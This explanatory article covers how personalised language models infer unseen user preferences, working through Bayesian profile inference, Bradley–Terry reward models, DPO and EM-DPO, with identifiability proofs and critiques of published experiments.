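# Latent user profiles in personalised language model generation

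## What a latent user profile is and how a model acts without seeing it

A latent user profile is the set of facts and preferences about a person that should shape a language model's response but that the model is not given. Statisticians call a quantity latent when they cannot observe it directly and have to infer it from its effects. Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, have long relied on such profiles. The problem is harder for language models that adapt their writing to individual users, because their output is free text and almost anything about a person might be relevant to it.

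*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who ask an assistant, in the same words, for the best way to treat lower back pain. One is a physical therapist who wants anatomical detail and evidence-based protocols. The other is a patient with no medical background who wants simple guidance in plain language. A model that receives only the question has no basis for answering them differently, and the answer that suits the therapist hinders the patient.

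The therapist's training and taste for detail belong to the latent profile. The system has only the *observed profile*, which consists of stated facts, past choices, edits, old conversations and documents. From these it can compute an *inferred profile*, its estimate of the latent one, and store it as a type ("clinician"), a vector of numbers, a set of weights or a paragraph of text. An inferred profile can be wrong even when everything in the observed profile is true. *Prompt Tuning as User Inherent Profile Inference Machine* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024), a paper on recommender systems, treats the latent profile as a cause and behaviour as its effect. For example, a wealthy family background makes someone more likely to buy luxury goods, but the shop's log holds only the purchases. The system has to infer the background from the purchases, and usually more than one background could explain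 the same log.

### Why the preference is missing from the input

Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues write in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) that user information can be "unstated, contextual, or even subconscious". Each kind of missing information needs a different remedy.

The simplest case is a preference that the user could state but has not. Tsaknakis's team tested models on simulated users, which are programs (usually language models) that play a person with a profile fixed by the experimenters. One such user asked for restaurants in Mumbai and had a hidden preference against spicy food. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, discovered the preference with its third question, which was about dietary restrictions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, digressed to Maharashtra's regional dishes and festival calendar and did not discover it until its fifth question.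 Across the benchmark, success rates ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden details.

A preference can also depend on the request. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) describes a user who usually likes detailed explanations but wants a short one today. The user's past choices would mislead the model here, but the wording of the request shows that they want a short explanation. Often the wording gives no such indication. Bose and colleagues give the example of a person who likes rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology. A long history of mathematics questions is not enough to determine how to answer that person's first biology question.

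Preferences that the user has not formed, or has never noticed, are the hardest to handle. Someone buying a first pair of hiking boots cannot answer a question about lug depth without knowing what lugs are. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and asked them about ten of its features, one at a time. Participants could state a preference, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. All of them needed help with at least one feature. They went on to state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after getting an explanation. The paper also introduces a shopping benchmark built around simulated users with unformed preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received the full preferences at the start. When it instead had five turns of conversation with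 the user, the two together ended on the right item 27.6% of the time. Part of that drop is due to the simulated user, who also had to recognise the right item in a list of five.

*DiscoverLLM* (2026) distinguishes discovering an intent that the user already leaned towards from constructing one through the conversation. In the second case, there was no latent preference to infer, and the assistant has some influence over what the user ends up wanting.

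Unnoticed preferences also appear in data from real people, though the evidence is less direct. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed the public PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 participants first rated how much they cared about attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity, and then scored actual responses. The feature most strongly tied to the scores was length, which was not in the survey. A response one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, with the other measured features held fixed. Participants' stated priorities did not predict how much weight they gave to length, but their written comments did. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less, so participants had some insight into their own tastes that the survey did not capture.

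### A profile lasts, a preference may apply once

In *VIBE-BENCH*, Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) define a profile as information about the user that exists before the current request and stays the same across all of that user's requests. They define a preference as whatever should guide the response to one particular request. The therapist's profession belongs in the profile, while "Include the protocols" is a preference that fits the back-pain question but would not suit a birthday poem. A system therefore needs a way to derive the preference for each request from the profile. In their survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the data similarly, using historical records for who the user is and the live exchange for what the user wants now.

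For simplicity, many methods assume a stable profile that does not depend on the prompt (the text of the request). Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *POPI*. People in the PRISM data did differ from one another in lasting ways, most of all in how much they liked long responses. But the median participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate an individual's weights well. Adding personal information improved the prediction of unseen choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 from using a better model of the average person. Fradkin and colleagues used 115,396 votes on Arena, a website where people compare anonymous responses from two models, to estimate how much tastes vary. They treated every vote as independent, so some of the variation they attribute to differences between people could come from one person wanting different things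 on different days.

### Scoring a response for a person

Most of the methods need a measure of how much a user would like a given response. A *reward model* provides this by taking a prompt and a response and returning a score. Developers usually train it on *comparisons*, each of which records one choice by a user between two or more responses to the same prompt.

The link between scores and choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a rule from 1952. If $r(x, A)$ is the score of response $A$ to prompt $x$, then

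$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1.39 gives the higher-scoring response an 80% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the response the user chose and $y^-$ is the one the user passed over.

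The rule allows for inconsistent choices. A user who prefers brief answers will sometimes pick a long one, because it was better or because they clicked carelessly, and the model treats that as an unlikely event rather than a contradiction.

A single score function works poorly when users' preferences conflict. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. Training on their pooled choices pulls the scores of the two responses together, so the reward model ends up indifferent between them even though neither user is. The solution is to let the score depend on the user, as $r_z(x, y)$, where $z$ stands for the user's profile, but the system does not observe $z$.

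### Infer, then generate

Methods for working with a profile the model cannot see differ greatly in detail but share two steps. They first infer the profile from whatever signals the user has left, then generate a response conditioned on the inferred profile.

In its ideal form the first step is Bayes' rule. Start with a prior $p(z)$, the share of each profile in the population. Multiply it by the probability that a user with that profile would have made each of the recorded choices $c_1, c_2, \dots$, which the Bradley–Terry model supplies, and rescale so that the results sum to one:

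$$p(z \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) \;\propto\; p(z) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid z).$$

This is the *posterior*, the probabilities assigned to possible profiles after the user's choices have come in. The ideal second step keeps all of it. For each candidate response, average the score over every profile that remains possible, weighted by its posterior probability, and write the response with the highest average:

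$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{z} p(z \mid c_1, \dots, c_n)\; r_z(x, y).$$

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes the same chain, from uncertain beliefs to expected value to chosen action, and reports that pretrained models often fail at such tasks. It also notes that a model can pick the right action without holding the right beliefs, because many different beliefs lead to the same action.

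Hardly any deployed method would compute the full sum, and most systems replace it with a single best guess. One practical reason is that a language model takes one prompt with one description of the user, so averaging over fifty possible users means scoring every candidate response fifty times. Bose's team average over hidden user types when predicting what a person wants, but then give the model that writes the response a single predicted profile. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) likewise computes a full posterior over reward weights but builds the personalised model from the average weights alone.

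Using only the average profile is also fully justified mathematically when the score is linear in the profile, meaning that the score is a weighted sum of features such as length and formality, with the profile supplying the weights. The average score over all profiles then equals the score under the average profile. Fradkin and colleagues rely on this, so their system needs only the posterior mean to pick a response.

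Using only the most probable profile can give a worse response than averaging over profiles. Suppose a system puts 60% on "wants it brief" and 40% on "wants detail", and a short answer with the detail underneath would satisfy three quarters of either group. Averaging picks that combined answer, with an expected satisfaction of 75%. A system that uses only "wants it brief" writes the brief answer, which satisfies only the first group, so its expected satisfaction is 60%. The linear argument also doesn't help much when the profile is a sentence for a language model to read, because the midpoint between "brief" and "detailed" is a medium-length answer, which may suit nobody.

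Some methods never compute a posterior. Lee and colleagues object that several earlier systems store each user as a fixed point, which makes users with consistent choices and users with scattered ones look equally well understood.

### Brief or detailed: the example in full

In a small invented population, sixty per cent of users want brief answers and forty per cent want detailed ones. When offered one of each, a user picks the preferred kind with probability 0.8, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score difference of 1.39. The system can write either kind perfectly, and a user is satisfied when given the preferred kind.

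A system that ignores who the user is should write briefly for everyone. It satisfies 60%. (A shared reward model would lean the same way, but weakly. Brief answers win 56% of the pooled choices, a lead of only 0.24, although every single user has a lead of 1.39 in one direction or the other.)

Now suppose the system observes one choice. Of all users, 48% want brief answers and pick the brief one, while 8% want detail but pick the brief one anyway. After a brief choice, the posterior probability that the user wants brevity is 48/56, or about 86%. Another 32% want detail and pick the detailed answer, while 12% want brevity but pick the detailed one. After a detailed choice, the probability that the user wants detail is 32/44, about 73%. The system's best policy in both cases is to write the kind of answer the user picked, which satisfies 48% + 32% = 80% of users.

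With two choices there are three possible records.

| Choices on record | Users who want brief | Users who want detail | System writes | Users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both brief | 38.4% | 1.6% | Brief | 38.4% |
| One of each | 19.2% | 12.8% | Brief | 19.2% |
| Both detailed | 2.4% | 25.6% | Detailed | 25.6% |
| **Total** | 60% | 40% | | **83.2%** |

The second choice raises accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, compared with twenty for the first. It helps only if it changes what the system writes, which happens only when the user first picked detail and then picked brief. The two choices cancel, the posterior returns to 60–40, and the system switches to brevity. That switch is right for 9.6% of all users and wrong for 6.4%, which accounts for the 3.2-point gain. For everyone else, the second choice changes the system's confidence but not its response.

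Returns do not shrink steadily, either. A third choice breaks the ties and lifts the figure to 89.6%.

All this assumes that the system knows the 60–40 split and the 0.8 in advance. Work on EM-DPO, a method for finding hidden types of user, has examined the limits a system faces when it must learn these numbers from the choices.

### The profile gap

The *true-profile baseline* is a system that receives each user's real type. It satisfies 100% of users, which is what perfect inference would achieve. The system that wrote briefly for everyone is the *generic baseline*. It ignores the user and scores 40 points lower. The *profile gap* is the difference in quality between the true-profile baseline and a system that has to infer the profile. It is 20 points after one choice and 16.8 after two.

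The true-profile baseline reaches 100% here only because the example assumes perfect writing. A real model given the true profile can still write a poor response, and inferring the profile more accurately will not fix that.

Since raw scores differ from one test to another, it helps to state how much of the distance between the two baselines a method covers. Bose and colleagues publish their results this way:

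$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{generic}}}{S_{\text{true profile}} - S_{\text{generic}}} \times 100.$$

In the example, one choice closes 50% of the gap and two close 58%. Progress is slower with realistic tastes. Fradkin and colleagues simulated 200 users from the tastes they estimated on Arena, and had their system choose among ten models' responses to each prompt. Ten choices closed 29% of the gap between serving average tastes and serving each user's known tastes, and forty closed 58%. Each simulated user has seventeen tastes, covering things like tables, emoji, links and the importance of accuracy, and each choice gives a little information about many of them at once.

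Real populations are also more lopsided than 60–40, at least on length. Fradkin's team estimate that only 9% of Arena users prefer shorter responses when everything else is equal. With a 91–9 split in the example and the same 0.8, a single choice is no longer enough to change what the system does. Even after a user picks the shorter answer, the odds are still about five to two that they prefer longer ones. The system would need to see two short choices in a row before switching to shorter answers, and the gain would be about two points. Users with unusual tastes are the hardest to identify, even though they have the most to gain from personalisation.

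The choice of generic baseline can make a method look more effective than it is. Bose's team tested their own system, CAPE, which asks a new user five questions, on medical, mathematical and everyday reasoning problems. They used simulated users and an LLM judge (a language model that grades responses). Compared with a model that had no preference information, CAPE closed 77% to 87% of the gap. But a system that asked nothing and gave everyone the average person's profile closed 72% to 82%. Both baselines ignore who the user is, but measured from the average profile, CAPE's five questions closed 16% to 29% of the remaining gap.

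## EM-DPO: hidden types of user, and what choices can reveal about them

A real system has to learn from users' comparisons of responses how common each type of user is and how reliably users choose, often without knowing anything else about them. EM-DPO is a training method for this situation that sorts users into a few hidden types according to their choices and trains a separate language model for each type. In theory, how well this can work depends heavily on whether users pick from two responses or from three.

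### What pooled training learns

Ordinary preference training fits one score function to everyone's comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that function becomes when users differ and the reward model cannot see who they are. With unlimited data, it ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a quantity from voting theory. The Borda count of a response is the chance that a random user prefers it to a random alternative:

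$$\text{BC}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \text{ preferred to } y' \mid x, z)\big],$$

where $z$ is the user's hidden profile and $y'$ is drawn from the responses in the dataset.

A Borda count depends on how often a response wins and hardly at all on how much is at stake for each user. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a 4-point lead in utility already wins 98% of the time, so a 40-point lead can barely raise its win rate. Siththaranjan's team illustrate the consequence with a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled choices teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. This saves the majority a small annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they need to afford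 college.

Pooling is sometimes harmless. The same paper proves that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average score if users' departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. Advice about the Pell Grant breaks that condition, because users differ far more about it than about other advice.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where pooling users' preferences favours a response that hardly any of them likes much. Three equally common types of user score a short, a medium and a long summary as follows.

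| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but it beats each of the others in 50.3% of pooled choices, because types B and C prefer it to the long one and types A and C prefer it to the short one. Although the margin is tiny, more data only makes pooled training more likely to rank the medium summary first.

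The Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. Shirali's team estimated scores for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and found 306 where changing the mix of alternatives could reorder the answers. In 136 of those, the top answer changed.

Shirali and colleagues proved that anonymous two-way choices do not determine even the ranking of responses by average score, so no method can recover the average scores from these data alone. For example, if a third of users prefer response A to B by 4 points and the other two thirds prefer B by 1.05 points, their choices split 50–50, and A has the higher average by 0.63. If the letters are swapped, the choices still split 50–50 but B has the higher average, so it is impossible to distinguish the two populations from anonymous choices between A and B, however many are collected.

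### Scores without a reward model

EM-DPO builds on direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a 2023 method that trains a language model on comparisons without training a reward model first. The aim is a model $\pi$ whose responses score highly but which stays close to a starting model $\pi_0$. If $\lambda$ sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point, the best solution is known:

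$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

A response with a high score becomes more probable than it was at the start. DPO runs this relation backwards and reads a score off the change in probability:

$$s(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

This differs from $r(x,y)$ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. So $s$ can replace $r$ in the Bradley–Terry model, and training adjusts $\pi$ directly to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The EM-DPO experiments use $\lambda = 0.1$. With this value, if training has made response A three times as probable as before and B half as probable, the scores differ by $0.1 \times \log 6 \approx 0.18$, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that users choose A about 54% of the time.

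DPO still assumes one set of tastes. Applied to a mixed population, it inherits the Borda ranking.

### Learning the types and the models together

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that every user belongs to one of $K$ types, but that the data do not record which. The data must show which comparisons came from the same user, but need not include anything else about that user.

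EM-DPO could train a model for each type of user if the users' types were known, but it needs those models to work out the types. Expectation–maximisation (the "EM" in the name) is the standard statistical method for circular problems like this. It alternates between two steps.

In the E-step, the system holds the $K$ models fixed and computes the probability $\gamma_{ik}$ that user $i$ belongs to type $k$:

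$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \eta_l \prod_j P_l(c_{ij})}.$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the current estimate of the share of users who belong to type $k$, $c_{ij}$ is the user's $j$-th choice, and $P_k(c_{ij})$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to that choice through its implied scores. This is the posterior from Bayes' rule, with estimates in place of the known quantities. When the user picks from three or more responses, the formula for a single choice becomes

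$$P_k(y \text{ chosen from } Y) = \frac{e^{s_k(x,y)}}{\sum_{y' \in Y} e^{s_k(x,y')}},$$

which reduces to Bradley–Terry for two.

In the M-step, the system holds the type probabilities fixed and updates everything else. Each share $\eta_k$ becomes the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over all users. Each model then trains with DPO on the whole dataset, with each comparison by user $i$ weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$. In the brief-or-detailed example, a user's single choice of the detailed answer would count 0.73 towards the "detail" model and 0.27 towards the "brief" one. As the models become more different, the next E-step produces type probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

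If EM-DPO started from $K$ identical models, every user would be equally likely to belong to each type, so all the models would receive the same weights and stay identical. Chidambaram's team therefore start from a rough grouping by k-means, a simple clustering algorithm. They acknowledge that the outcome is sensitive to this start and that the procedure can settle on a poor solution. They choose $K$ by testing different values on a small group of users whose preferences they know in detail. A fixed list of types only approximates the differences between users. VPL, for instance, gives each user a continuous vector instead.

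### One model for users of unknown type

EM-DPO ends with $K$ specialised models, and a new user with no history could belong to any of the types. For this case Chidambaram and colleagues train one further model that tries not to fail any type badly. They define the *regret* of type $k$ as the score its users lose by getting the shared model $\pi$ in place of their own model $\pi_k$:

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k}[r_k(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_k(x,y)].$$

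The shared model should minimise the largest of these regrets, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Training begins with equal weights on the types. After a few batches of weighted DPO, the system measures each type's regret, raises the weights of the types with the largest regrets, and trains again.

In the brief-or-detailed example, writing briefly for everyone satisfies 60% of users but none of those who want detail. Tossing a coin between brief and detailed answers halves the worst regret but satisfies only 50% of users overall. A short answer with the detail underneath, which suits three quarters of each group, does better than both policies on both measures. Protecting the worst-off type therefore reduces overall satisfaction much less when such a compromise exists.

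Regret is a better basis for comparing types than raw scores. Comparisons reveal only the differences between a type's scores, so they can't establish which type has the lowest score. Regret is the gap between a type's score for a given model and its score for the model that suits it best, so any constant added to all of that type's scores cancels.

### Why one two-way choice per user is not enough

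All of this presupposes that the choices contain enough information to find the types. A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Chidambaram and colleagues examined whether the distribution of tastes in a population is identifiable, in a simplified setting where each response has a list of measurable features $\psi(x,y)$, such as length and formality, and each user has a vector of weights $\beta$ on them:

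$$r(x,y) = \beta^{\top}\psi(x,y).$$

Suppose that there are infinitely many users and each makes a single two-way choice. Let half of them have weights $\beta$ and the other half exactly the opposite, $-\beta$. For any two responses A and B, write $t = \beta^{\top}(\psi(x,A) - \psi(x,B))$ for the lead that the first half gives to A. The second half gives A a lead of $-t$. The share of all users who choose A is then

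$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(t) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-t) = \tfrac12\,\sigma(t) + \tfrac12\,\big(1 - \sigma(t)\big) = \tfrac12.$$

The result is one half for every pair of responses and every $\beta$, including $\beta = 0$. If half the users love long answers and half hate them, their pooled choices look exactly like those of people who don't care about length. Data from more users or more prompts will not distinguish the two groups.

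Chidambaram et al. sometimes state the conclusion for any finite number of two-way choices per user, but their proof covers only one choice per user. In the example, a second choice by the same person is enough to distinguish the split population from the indifferent one. Suppose there is a single feature, the split population has weights of 2 and −2, and the responses in each pair differ by 1 in that feature. A user from the split population will choose the response with more of the feature both times, or the one with less both times, with probability 79%, compared with 50% for an indifferent user.

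The proof also allows any distribution of tastes, whereas EM-DPO assumes a small number of types. Under that assumption, two-way choices can reveal more. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types is identifiable except in a vanishingly small set of cases, which includes the half-and-half population. According to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), this result holds when there are at least five items and the data cover every pair.

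That is less reassuring than it sounds. With a 51–49 split instead of 50–50, the response that the larger group favours by 2 points wins 50.8% of the time, and a population of nearly indifferent users would produce almost the same figure. Only slight differences across many pairs distinguish the two populations. The theorem also covers a fixed set of items that many people compare, whereas most responses in a language model's training data appear in only one comparison.

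### What a third option adds

Now let each user choose one response out of three, whose single feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1. Think of a short, a medium and a long answer. Half the users have $\beta = 2$ and half have $\beta = -2$. For a user with $\beta = 2$, the three options have scores −2, 0 and 2, so the chance of picking the middle one is

$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{-2} + e^{0} + e^{2}} = \frac{1}{0.14 + 1 + 7.39} \approx 0.117.$$

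| Feature of the option | Users with β = 2 | Users with β = −2 | Half of each | Everyone indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.6% | 86.7% | 44.1% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 11.7% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 1.6% | 44.1% | 33.3% |

The middle option gets about 12% of the choices from the split population and 33% from the indifferent one. In two-way contests within the split population, it does as well as either alternative, because half the users prefer it to the long answer and the other half prefer it to the short one. When all three are on offer, every user prefers one of the others. The middle option's share also shows how strong the tastes are, since it would be 24% with weights of 1 and −1.

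A third option mainly helps to discover which types exist, and does little to place an individual among known types. In this example, a user who picks the long answer out of three has a 98% chance of being a long-answer type, the same as if they had chosen between only long and short. A user who picks the middle answer reveals nothing about their type.

The general result comes from economics, where researchers have used the same model of choice for decades to study what people buy. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that one choice per person can determine the whole distribution of tastes. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem, it has four conditions:

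- Users choose from at least three options.
- The features of each option vary continuously over some region around zero.
- Users' tastes are independent of the options they see.
- Extreme tastes are rare enough for the averages of $\|\beta\|, \|\beta\|^2, \|\beta\|^3$ and so on (written $m_1, m_2, m_3, \dots$) to be finite and not grow too fast. Formally, $\sum_{l} m_l^{-1/l}$ must be infinite, which is true of normal and exponential distributions, among others.

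Scores must also be linear in known features, and choices must follow the logistic rule. Independence is plausible when a company assigns prompts to paid annotators at random. It fails in ordinary use of an assistant, where people write their own prompts, and a physical therapist and a patient ask different questions.

Asking each user for many varied two-way choices also works. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in scores:

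$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ preferred to } B)}{1 - P(A \text{ preferred to } B)} = \beta^{\top}\big(\psi(x,A) - \psi(x,B)\big).$$

Each pair of responses therefore gives one linear equation for $\beta$, so finding a user's $d$ weights takes at least $d$ pairs that differ in independent ways. In practice it takes more, because the equations assume the choice probabilities are known, and a single choice is only a noisy measure of its probability. The number of pairs needed grows with the number of features, which is why methods such as LoRe and PReF describe users by weights on a few shared reward functions. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that even large platforms may struggle to get repeated comparisons from one person.

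### The personality experiment

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated population designed to be difficult. They took 990 short phrases, such as "act wild and crazy", each with a score of −1, 0 or 1 on one of five personality traits. Each simulated user had one of three personalities, defined by a vector of weights on the traits. P1 and P2 had exactly opposite weights, and each made up 30% of users. The remaining 40% had P3, which put weight on two other traits. Each user chose once, from either two or three phrases. The researchers then trained Mistral 7B, a small open language model, and measured how often, for each personality, its implied score was higher for the phrase the user had chosen.

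| Training method | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with true labels | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| k-means groups, three-way choices | 0.560 | 0.562 | 0.591 |
| k-means groups, two-way choices | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.584 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 |

The true-profile baseline is DPO with true labels, and the generic baseline is ordinary DPO. The paper describes EM-DPO with three-way choices as performing best on both accuracy and reward margin (the chosen phrase's average lead in implied score). Its results contradict this, even if the true-label model is excluded. On P3, ordinary DPO and EM-DPO with two-way choices are both more accurate. On P1, the k-means method with three-way choices has a larger margin, 0.246 against 0.152.

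The theory does hold for the two opposite personalities, P1 and P2. Three-way choices raise EM-DPO's accuracy by 6.9 points on P1 and 3.4 on P2, but not on P3, which has no opposite in the population. Ordinary DPO does well on P3 because the choices of P1 and P2 cancel in the pooled data, so P3's tastes are the only consistent ones to learn.

However, EM-DPO with three-way choices closes only about 15% of the profile gap. Weighted by group size, accuracy is 58.0% for ordinary DPO, 60.4% for three-way EM-DPO and 74.4% with true labels. With two-way choices, EM-DPO closes almost none of the gap. User types that are identifiable with unlimited data can still be hard to learn from the data available.

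The scoring also favours EM-DPO. The method trained four models, and for each personality the researchers reported whichever had the largest margin on that group's test data. A deployed system would have to work out the user's type before picking a model, and would sometimes pick wrongly. The settings list 256 evaluation examples. If each accuracy was measured on that many, its standard error is about 3 points, which is as large as EM-DPO's shortfall on P3 and not much smaller than some of its gains.

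### The opinion polls

In a second experiment, the simulated users came from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. They chose each answer to a poll question as often as real respondents in their country had. For example, simulated Mexican users supported using the army against drug traffickers 84% of the time. Each user answered 32 questions, so the proof about single two-way choices does not apply.

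| Training method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with true labels | 0.703 | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.779 |
| EM-DPO | 0.710 | 0.715 | 0.747 | 0.767 |
| k-means groups | 0.702 | 0.718 | 0.747 | 0.765 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.681 | 0.732 | 0.754 | 0.754 |

When countries are weighted by their number of users, true labels improve on ordinary DPO by less than one percentage point, so there was very little gap for EM-DPO to close. Ordinary DPO beats EM-DPO in Indonesia and Mexico. EM-DPO has larger reward margins than the true-label model in all four countries, which Chidambaram's team take as a sign that it found structure within the national groups. They may be right, but accuracy did not rise along with the margins, so the models may simply have become more confident. The researchers had also picked each country's model for its margin.

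The shared model for users of unknown type did better. Its worst regret on the polls was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for an even mixture of the four specialised models. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. These regrets are for the four groups that EM-DPO inferred, even though the personality data contained three personalities, so they don't measure the regret for any type of user that the method failed to find.

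### Tastes that go together

Three-way choices reveal more than two-way choices under the probit model as well as the logistic rule. In the probit model, users' scores for a set of items follow a joint normal distribution. The correlations between scores make personalisation possible because they let a system infer from a user's liking for one item that the same user will like another. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that two-way choices cannot determine these correlations, but that picking the best of three can. The simplest case resembles the earlier proof. If all items have the same average score, every two-way choice splits 50–50, whatever the correlations.

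In the experiments, a model was given a user's ranking of four items and had to predict the user's choice between two others. On artificial data with equal averages and strong correlations, training on best-of-three choices gave 79% accuracy, and training on two-way choices gave 50%. The benefit was much smaller on real ratings of films, jokes and sushi. Best-of-three training improved on two-way training of the same probit model by up to about five percentage points, but it rarely beat a plain logistic model with no correlations by more than one or two. Some items in these datasets are popular with nearly everyone, so a model can predict many choices without any information about the user.

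Correlations were more useful for choosing a set of items. The best two-item sushi menu according to the logistic model was two cuts of tuna. The best-of-three model instead paired tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion and appeals to people who care less for tuna.

### What a split vote means

A 50–50 vote may come from a divided population, from fickle users, or from users who had no preference and picked something because the form required it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proved that anonymous two-way choices reveal only the overall split of the vote, so they cannot show which explanation is correct. A divided population calls for personalisation, fickle users for averaging out the noise, and users with no preference for a further question.

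Two changes to data collection separate them. An "I can't decide" button measures how many users have no preference. Asking the same person the same question twice measures lasting differences between people, through a neat identity: the rate at which two different users disagree, minus the rate at which one user disagrees with themselves, equals half the variance between users. (The variance is that of each user's average answer, with the two options coded as 1 and −1.)

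In the brief-or-detailed population, two different users disagree 49% of the time, and one user asked twice gives different answers 32% of the time. If everyone had the same tastes but answered inconsistently, both figures would be 49%. The 17-point gap shows that there are different types of user, and it can be measured without offering a third option. The method assumes that a user's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first. People who remember and repeat their first answer would look more consistent than they are, which would inflate the estimated gap. Saravanan's team tested their results only on artificial data that they generated from the same model.

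Shirali and colleagues also rely on linked answers. They showed that pairs of comparisons by the same person are enough to estimate how widely users' tastes vary, and they used the estimate to correct DPO. In a small simulation with three types, ordinary DPO favoured responses in the middle, while the corrected version moved towards those with the highest average score. The correction is approximate. To learn the average exactly, their DPO-style method needs a label from every type on every comparison, and it must then discard each comparison on which the types disagree. They proved that with more than three types, no training objective of this kind can avoid discarding those comparisons.

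### A method for anonymised feedback

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) presents P3L, a method that trains on comparisons with no user identities and then personalises behaviour. This might seem to be what the proofs rule out. The tasks are simulated driving and robot control rather than writing, but the statistical problem is the same.

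P3L turns each recorded run of behaviour into a vector and, for every comparison, subtracts the rejected run's vector from the preferred run's. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these differences vary most. P3L treats each direction and each opposite direction as a separate possible taste. When a new user answers some comparisons, P3L gives more weight to the directions that predict those answers well.

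The crowd's choices have little effect on the principal components. Reversing a choice flips the sign of a difference vector $v$, but principal component analysis uses products of the form $vv^{\top}$, and $(-v)(-v)^{\top} = vv^{\top}$. The choices affect the result only through the average difference, which the analysis subtracts first. In a population split evenly between $\beta$ and $-\beta$, that average tends to zero, so the components mostly describe how the runs differ from one another, regardless of who preferred them.

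So the impossibility result still applies to P3L. The method assumes that people's tastes lie along the directions in which behaviour varies most, and it learns each person's position along those directions from their own labelled answers, so it also relies on many choices per user. Its predictions are good when the assumption holds. In a task where a robot arm reaches for one of four targets, the anonymous version predicted users' choices with 93.5% accuracy, against 54.7% for a single shared reward model.

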